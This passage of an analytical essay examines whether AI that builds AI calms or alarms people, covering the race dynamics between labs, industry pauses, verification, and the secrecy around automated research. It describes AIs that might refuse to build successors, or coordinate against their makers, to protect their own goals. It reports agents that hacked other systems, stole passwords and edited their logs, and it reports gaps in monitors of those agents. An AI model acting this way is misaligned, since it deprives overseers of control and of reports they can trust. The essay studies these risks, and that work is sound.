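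Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts to dismantle the first one's hardware for its steel. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the first has built a stronger competitor. The first AI may also have a different goal from the one its makers wrote down. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want food and sex. An AI might likewise have picked up goals that were only correlated with success in training, and it couldn't copy those into a successor without first understanding how it works itself.

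Salib argues that an AI's behavior would depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
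| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

The danger is high only in the orders where the AI learns to align a successor before it sees the risk. Salib thinks these orders are unlikely, because an agent can hardly solve a problem it hasn't noticed. The third order is the most likely, since seeing the risk is easiest and alignment is hardest. GPT-4 could already explain the standard arguments about AI risk, while nobody has solved alignment.

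The most serious weakness of this argument for calm is that companies choose which models to keep. If one model declined to work on its successor and another did the work, the company would retrain or drop the first. Salib relies on the same kind of selection elsewhere in the post, noting that developers would discard AIs that visibly cheated their training. In 2026 Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code, including code for building later models, so any reluctance hasn't been strong enough to stop the work.

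Human behaviour also counts against the argument. Many people who build AI understand the risk, can't yet align a much more capable system, and carry on anyway, partly because they expect others to do it if they don't. Salib replies that AIs might avoid this problem, since results in game theory suggest they could cooperate more easily than people can. A defender could also say that today's models lack stable goals to protect, so their compliance shows little about how later models would behave.

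Both replies make the argument less comforting. A group of AIs that coordinated to block their makers' plans, to protect goals nobody had given them, would be acting outside human control. If a company announced that its model had refused to help build the next one for fear of being replaced, people would probably be more frightened. The refusal might still make people safer for a time, but only until the AI learned to align successors with its own goals, which might differ from human goals.

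This claim also fits badly with Drexler's, so no one can take comfort from both at once. If AI-built AI is a loose collection of tools and people, there is no single agent with a self to protect. If there is such an agent, the reassurance that it's all ordinary engineering no longer applies.

### Alarm that people can foresee

All four claims are predictions about how people will see AI later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that such predictions should affect what people believe now. Carlsmith had noticed that when a new model comes out, many people who hadn't worried about AI try it and start to worry. That is reasonable if the model surprised them. But people who already expect much more capable AI, and expect it to alarm them, have no reason to wait until it arrives to start worrying.

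Carlsmith's example was GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If they feel calm and say 10%, they are ignoring what they expect to learn. If they say 42%, there is an 80% chance that their worry will rise to 50% and a 20% chance that it will fall to 10%. The fall would be four times as large as the rise but is only a quarter as likely, so the expected change is zero.

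The same reasoning limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. If someone's estimate of the risk is now p, and they see a chance q that it will one day be x times as high, then p must be at least q × xp, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. David Thorstad, whose doubts about the singularity came up earlier, once put the risk at one in five million. To be consistent, someone with that estimate would have to think the chance of it ever reaching even 1% was no more than one in 50,000. Carlsmith notes that Thorstad's larger objection may be that such estimates make little sense at all.

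Carlsmith had made the same mistake in an earlier report, which gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI did exist. Carlsmith realised that anyone facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would be far more frightened than someone who put the risk at 8%.

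The argument works only for people who trust their later judgment. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem likely once the plane takes off, but that shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts later judgments about AI because they will be better informed. If advanced AI then seems less frightening than expected, that counts as evidence too.

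Anyone who predicts that AI-built AI will calm people down therefore has to explain why it will. If the calm will come from evidence, such as safety methods that work, then people who expect that evidence can already be somewhat calmer. If it will come from habit, they should disregard it, just as they should disregard fear that comes from a phobia. Carlsmith admits that habit is strong. When a feared ability arrives, people still have the same apartment and the same back pain, so they conclude that it can't be what they were afraid of. Altman describes the same habituation and finds it reassuring.

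People can partly protect themselves by writing down in advance what would alarm them. If someone had asked people in 2023 whether they would be alarmed by AI agents breaking out of a test and hacking into another company, most would presumably have said yes.

### What happened in 2026

In the forum post *AIs will greatly change research engineering*, Greenblatt (2025) expected a period of one and a half to four years in which AI would greatly speed up engineering at AI companies without taking over their research. During this period, people, especially inside the companies, would pay more attention to AI, to its use in automating AI research, and to the chance that powerful abilities would arrive soon. More attention need not mean more worry, but it would leave fewer people calm simply because they hadn't noticed what was happening.

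Greenblatt also expected people to make two opposite mistakes. Some would say the intelligence explosion had already happened "and it was fine", although the forecasters they were mocking had predicted an explosion only at a much higher level of automation. Others would repeatedly and wrongly announce that full automation was months away. A commenter under the post expected the wider public to react little until AI had fully automated AI research.

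Most of this fits what followed. Worry spread among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI as their models took over more of the work, while the public's balance of concern and excitement hardly changed. In September 2026 the sceptical essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* appeared, and two months later several forecasters said that superintelligence might be a year away. Nobody can yet say whether those alarms were premature. One year is also too little to isolate the effect of AI-built AI on worry, because it arrived together with more capable models and a series of accidents, and any of these could have frightened people.

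The accidents most directly support Shah's claim that problems would show up early. Piper describes agents that broke into other companies' systems, stole passwords and edited their own logs to hide what they had done, sometimes when nobody had asked for anything of the kind. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano had said that evidence from more powerful systems was the main thing that might change his mind. His example was an AI that behaved well until it saw a chance to do otherwise, then turned on people without causing a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 don't clearly fit that description, since many of the agents seem to have been cheating on a task rather than waiting for a chance to turn on people. But by late 2026 Christiano, whose account of gradual change is the basis of the argument for worrying less, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

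These warnings didn't calm the people who paid attention to them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, links the incidents to growing calls from researchers for a slowdown. Shah's argument requires a reaction like this, because people fix problems when they see them and worry. People who were reassured by the gradual pace would have less reason to fix anything. Researchers also have to hear about the problems, and Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known of one incident for many months before disclosing it.

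## The argument that AI-built AI would start a race

Seeing a problem early helps only if the people who see it can afford to stop and fix it, and in a race they may believe they can't. The argument that AI-built AI would start such a race has three premises:

1. A lead in AI research would grow by itself, because whoever had the best AI would also have the best AI researchers.
2. Coming second would therefore be very costly.
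3. So each competitor would cut caution to get ahead or stay ahead.

The first premise is uncertain, since the estimates of r leave open whether progress in AI would keep feeding on itself. But companies and states might race merely because they expect a lead to grow, even if it wouldn't.

### Why second place might cost a state more than a company

AI companies have so far survived coming second. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as now winning the race and beating OpenAI "at its own game", so OpenAI's early lead was not decisive. A lead could become decisive if research sped up. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, note that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress became much faster, the same delay would put a company much further ahead of everyone else, perhaps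 far enough to give it a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

Many people inside the companies already feel the pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employees' statement on slowing automated research that now has 1,386 signatures, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, has accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

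A state has more to lose than a company from falling behind, because it may no longer be able to defend itself, whereas a company can copy the winner's product or merge with the winner. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They add that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first. The third premise is therefore incomplete for states, because a government that fears losing could try to stop the leader instead of speeding up its own work.

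### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the third premise mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

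Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the second team limits how careful the winner can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety is

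min(1, Δ/e).

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and a 20% chance of success is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. The leader can't risk choosing a safety of 0.5, because the second team could then win with a safety of almost 0.3, which would be better for it than the 0.25 it would get from losing.

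With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

In the model, a team far ahead of its rivals is the safest, because it can take more precautions and still win. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety. The race is most dangerous when it is close and the teams dread losing to each other.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

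Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. They compared three cases: teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's. In each case, capabilities are random, between zero and a maximum called µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the results of their formulas when µ is 2.

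| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% chance of disaster | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 67% |

For the two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1, cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a point of risk for nothing. The gain and the loss balance, so neither team cuts safety. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the loss is smaller and all of them cut safety heavily. A team that can see a rival close behind has an even clearer reason to cut.

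Teams are sometimes safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when teams know everyone's capability and 56% when they know only their own. The chance is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but a company that tests its models every week will know its own.

The model can show which changes would help and which would hurt. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies.

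### What a lead that grows by itself would do

The race in the model happens in a single step, so the lead has no time to grow. Suppose every lead doubles before the finish. If the ground a team gains by cutting corners doubles too, the teams make the same choices and finish in the same order. But if the leader has already pulled away when the teams decide how careful to be, it can be more careful. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 instead of 0.2 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8.

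A growing lead therefore becomes dangerous only through the second premise, because people who expect the winner to take everything will dread coming second. If the lead and enmity both double, the chance of disaster goes back to 60%. The danger is greatest while the competitors are still close but already expect the winner to become unbeatable.

The US companies seem to be close to that point now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the gap is three months between American companies and nine months between the two countries, the countries would have to be three times as hostile to each other as the companies are for their race to be equally dangerous. They may well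 be, since Amodei doesn't describe a win by OpenAI in the terms used for a win by an authoritarian state.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, and can't be sure how safe their own work is. Readers of the paper have suggested adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that some safety work also makes a system more useful. OpenAI's two-week pause in training supports the second point, since poor safety slowed the company down.

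Unlike real competitors, the teams in the model also agree about the risk. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves fast and 60% if somebody else does. By its own estimate, dropping out would double the risk of a bad outcome, from 20% to 40%, so it would keep racing even if it felt no enmity. If every company thinks itself the most careful, they will all race for the sake of safety. An outside judge of how safe each company is might help with this, but reducing enmity wouldn't.

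### What the companies offered and what they did

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company stopping alone would change who was in front but achieve much less than a joint pause. Fudan University, in Shanghai, calls this a conditional, collective pause. A company in the model would likewise prefer everyone to be careful but won't be fully careful by itself. The offer also committed Anthropic to little, because nobody had yet built the verification systems it depended on.

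When the employees' statement appeared in July, critics called it naive about China and an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), they also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since each company could stop only its own work.

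In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

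Karpf objects that Anthropic, the company in front, was asking everyone to slow down while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound everybody equally would help Anthropic keep its lead. But rivals who were behind also agreed, which they had little reason to do if the plan helped only the leader. Their agreement was only a public statement that committed them to very little.

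Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety-related projects.

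Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is real. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Moving a hundred people is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, so at least some of the sacrifice was probably real.

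OpenAI also slowed down that autumn, when it shelved an Astra model because of safety problems. RogerDearnaley thinks OpenAI lost about as much time as Anthropic did from its own delay. Shelving the model is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay, because a company may hold back a faulty product for purely commercial reasons.

These delays count against a crude version of the race argument, in which competition rules out any caution. But they fit well with the model, in which a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Six weeks is less than the few months that separate the US companies. It would be better evidence against the argument if a company knowingly gave up first place, or if one in second place slowed down while the leader did not.

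Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's prices are weak evidence, and investors may have expected a delay this short to cost Anthropic almost nothing.

### How much time the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its research, so its staff and agents can keep finding better methods to use when the run starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

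Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a second measure, aimed more directly at AI that builds AI. A legal speed limit would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

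*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a separate estimate, made with the AI Futures Project's model.

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
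| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. It isn't many times longer, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. They also come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

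Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits would delay superintelligence by less than a year. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months. But the ratio was higher for the 14-day wait, so it seems to fall as the wait gets longer, and the wait would probably have to be longer than that.

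Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver should stop. The comparison is fair if the danger is as close as Häggström thinks, but it hardly addresses what one developer among several could do.

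The estimates suggest that if Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it could lose 37 days and stay in front, but would lose its lead if delayed by 126 days. Anthropic accepted the shorter delay on its own but asked for the longer one to be required by law. This fits the race argument's prediction, and it is the strongest evidence for that argument among the companies' actions in 2026.

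### Checking that others have stopped

A long pause would therefore need an agreement, and each party would have to know that the others were keeping it. Anthropic says this is harder than arms control because a country can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo. Chips and electricity have many ordinary uses, so buying them doesn't prove that someone is training a model. Whoever secretly continued while the others paused could also take the lead. The parties would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved similar problems before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it took decades to build the inspections and trust.

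A waiting period would be easier to check than a complete halt. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a company file a hash of each new model version with an auditor. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one of the model's parameters would change the code. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The law might start with 10 days and later require as many as 90. An auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for instance to fight a model that was already causing damage.

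The hash shows that a particular model existed on a particular day, but it can't rule out that the company is using another model it never filed. To rule that out, somebody has to see what is running on the company's computers. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In the race model, teams take more risks when they know more about their rivals. This seems to count against this kind of openness, but the teams in the model have no way to make an agreement, so they can use what they know only to race. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The finding is still a reason to limit what an auditor passes on. An evaluator who told one company that its rival was three weeks behind might make the race worse. A hash has an advantage here because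 it doesn't reveal what the model can do.

Verification looks feasible among a handful of American companies, though Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, thought in September that they were still far from it. He told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns so far were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The AI Futures Project believes the US government could today require its companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation. Verification between the United States and China is much harder, because each would have to admit the other's inspectors, or people both trusted, to places where it does military as well as commercial work.

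### China, chips and the length of the lead

Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

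The two differ mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and hardly mentions agreements with other countries as a condition. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress. A lead of 6 to 12 months covers much of the time needed if a year is enough, but if safety takes five years, the United States would lose its lead long before the work was done, and only an agreement with China could provide the time. In July the AI Futures Project proposed such a plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power among more companies and countries. In the race model, more competitors usually mean less caution, so spreading power would add to the danger unless the agreement held.

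The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. It restricts exports of advanced chips, and Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking agreement on safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

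In the model, chip controls help if they increase the lead more than they increase enmity. If they doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. But if the Chinese government took the controls as proof that the United States meant to dominate it, and enmity rose to 1, the chance would return to 60%. Controls combined with talks are therefore more promising than controls alone. Amodei's essay mentions a small step of this kind, a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

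### Whether talk of a race creates one

Enmity in the model depends on what each side believes about losing. Arguing that a race is likely could therefore help cause one, because a government or company persuaded that second place means ruin becomes more willing to take risks, even if that belief is false.

Mowshowitz makes a related charge, that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and that this pushes others to do the same. He is responding to the company's stated aim of a "race to the top", in which it builds AI carefully and others copy its good practices. Amodei gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Amodei concedes part of Mowshowitz's point, writing that a company has more influence on others when it leads,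 but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

It is hard to say how much talk of superintelligence contributes to the race. The companies would compete for customers and investors even if nobody had mentioned it. Such talk probably matters more between governments, which can't judge from a market how far behind they are and must rely on what experts and companies say about the stakes. Those companies have an interest in what governments conclude, since a government that fears losing to China is less likely to restrain them.

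### The case for preparing to slow down

The Institute for Progress supports preparing a slowdown even though it generally wants faster innovation. Fist and Khan take the employees' statement to make three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow it down is a good way to deal with the risks. They find the first two uncertain but plausible. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills shocked governments and companies in the spring, and Fist and Khan can't rule out that automated research would produce jumps in capability that large every week. They argue that faster progress in areas such as virus design would leave defenders even less time to prepare.

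Their main worry about policy is that politicians who wait for a crisis will choose badly. They cite a recently proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow AI research but also keep new computing power from helping the economy grow or solving social problems. They want the government to identify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and give companies reasons to move people and chips away from them. Those people and chips could go to safety research, defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, or useful products such as AlphaFold.

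Fist and Khan think this could also win over people who disagree about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will ever fully automate research can accept a limit that applies only if it does, because they expect the limit never to take effect. The proposal depends heavily on whether anyone can define and measure the threshold. The dispute over whether Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold suggests that this will be difficult, and companies in a close race would have strong reason to argue that they were still below it.

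The plan calls for seven kinds of preparation, including more openness about automated research, better verification technology, groundwork for international cooperation and a longer American lead. A reader objected that extending the lead would speed up work that the rest of the plan might need to slow down. Fist and Khan present a longer lead as extra time to manage the risks, and the race model partly supports them. But the model assumes that the leader always uses its spare lead for safety, while a real company or government could use it to get further ahead.

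## The argument that a race would hide what is happening

Outsiders can judge what a leading company does with its lead only if they can see inside it. People who expect a race think companies will keep outsiders from seeing in, because a company that fears being overtaken has reason to hide its speed and methods. The danger would then grow while the public knew less about it. In October, Perrigo (2026) already described the race to build self-improving AI as secretive in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, and presented a new study of the companies' efforts as "a rare look".

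### Four ways to lose sight of progress

Progress inside an AI company can be hard to see for four reasons:

1. The company uses its strongest models itself and doesn't release them.
2. It withholds evidence, for instance by blacking out parts of a report.
3. It makes true statements that leave a milder impression than everything it knows.
4. AI does the work so fast, and in such quantity, that people can't follow it.

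When work moves too fast to follow, even the company's own managers may not know what is happening, though nobody is keeping it secret.

As research speeds up, the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones the public can see grows, even if companies become no more secretive. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it. If research doubles in speed, those three months contain six months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the speed, they contain two and a half years of it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. An outsider with access to the same model would still see less of what it can do.

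A company may also keep a model to itself because it thinks the model is dangerous. Employees who believe their strongest models are unsafe to release are in effect asking for a larger gap between what the company has and what the public sees. Withholding those models may well be the right choice, but it can hide progress as effectively as competition does.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. In this sense, people have oversight if they understand the work and use that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in code that AI wrote. Automation increases the need for oversight because agents run more experiments and make more decisions per day, and each decision may matter more. It can also reduce how much oversight the research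 gets, because researchers who stop doing the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge that helps them notice mistakes.

Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave logs of what they did, and a company can watch them constantly, which no human employee would accept. AI can do some of the watching, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. But Chan and colleagues point out that a company able to oversee the work may not do so, since checking takes time and money. A company in a race will be tempted to use the freed time for more research.

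Companies' own monitoring has had gaps even when no one intended to hide anything. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used up to July 21 to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

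The best-documented case of withheld evidence is METR's assessment of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The items it couldn't discuss include important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and much of this concerns future progress. Readers can examine the benchmark index, which describes the past year, but not the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration. The mathematics of self-feeding progress depends on whether such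 bottlenecks exist.

Anthropic's explanation, that rivals could use the evidence to go faster, is what the race argument predicts. The company didn't say that the evidence would embarrass it or endanger its staff's privacy. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, also defended the redactions by saying the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

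However, companies kept their methods from competitors long before AI could do research, so the redactions don't show that automation has made Anthropic more secretive. The explanation also fits a motive of caution, because a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, as Anthropic says it does, has a reason not to publish instructions for speeding up. An outsider can't tell how much Anthropic acted from caution and how much from commercial interest, since both would lead it to redact the same pages.

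The rest of METR's arrangement with Anthropic weakens the argument. Anthropic gave the evaluators test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training and forecasts for a future model. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A company determined to hide its acceleration would be unlikely to have let outsiders announce it. The news also spread quickly, with Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carrying the Associated Press account on the day METR published.

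So the public got the conclusion without most of the reasons for it. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. METR is more guarded, and notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted evidence also seems to have changed the headline figure very little, since the index alone gave 1.9 and METR's overall judgment was about 2, both with wide margins of error. It probably mattered more for METR's view of why progress had sped up and whether the speedup would continue.

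A cancelled check may deserve more attention than the redactions. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The hope that AI will do enough safety research in time depends heavily on that division, and no outsider has confirmed it. Readers can see that a passage has been redacted, but they couldn't have known about the cancelled check if METR hadn't mentioned it.

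Withheld evidence was much less of a problem earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study assessed the risk that agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR found that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference is probably that a company can usually explain how it controls its agents without revealing how to train a better one, whereas evidence about the speed of research is mixed with evidence about its methods. If so, companies will be most secretive about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

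Anthropic's openness should not be too reassuring, for another reason. Outsiders know about these redactions only because the company let someone look. A developer that refused all access would have no redactions to count, and might seem less secretive to anyone who judged by the number of redactions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a public and a private version, so what the company told the public can be compared with what it believed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relays the public message that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a factor of 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

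The two versions don't contradict each other. If the best estimate is below 2, "not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair report of it, but the words suggest a comfortable distance. Suppose Anthropic's best guess was 1.9 and it saw a two-in-three chance that the truth lay within about 20% of that. It would then have seen about a 40% chance that the true figure was already above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance, but not enough for a careful reader to call it "not yet".

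The factor of 2 also mattered because Anthropic's own policy uses a doubling as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nearly twelve weeks passed between the public statement and METR's account of the private report. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken almost six months.

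This is good evidence of selective description, but Anthropic was not hiding all its bad news. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page document in which the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. In the public version, the company also expressed less confidence than before that the risk from automated research was low. Mowshowitz notes that the company went further in late September, when it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the new model's abilities and risks. Most people don't read everything, but somebody who did could have worked out that the figure was near 2.

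### How concealment affects worry

If outsiders judge by released models and insiders by unreleased ones, both can react reasonably to what they see and still disagree widely. An outsider who saw only released models could have taken Claude Mythos Preview for a single jump, after which progress returned to normal, and so could reasonably have stayed calm in the summer of 2026.

This explains part of the difference in worry between forecasters and company staff, but it explains the wider public's feelings less well. Anthropic published the share of its code that Claude writes, with no visible effect on the balance of concern and excitement in Pew's surveys. Most Americans are already concerned about AI, though not specifically about AI that builds AI. Many of them have probably never seen the published evidence, so withholding the rest can't be what keeps them calm about that.

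Secrecy can also make people more worried. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August document moderately reassuring, provided the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Anyone who doubts that won't be reassured, however much the company publishes. Many Americans presumably would doubt it, since about three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

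How far a redaction should alarm anyone depends on how often companies redact harmless things. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the hidden evidence is alarming or harmless. If a company would black out alarming evidence 90% of the time and harmless evidence 60% of the time, seeing the redaction should raise the reader's estimate that it is alarming from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

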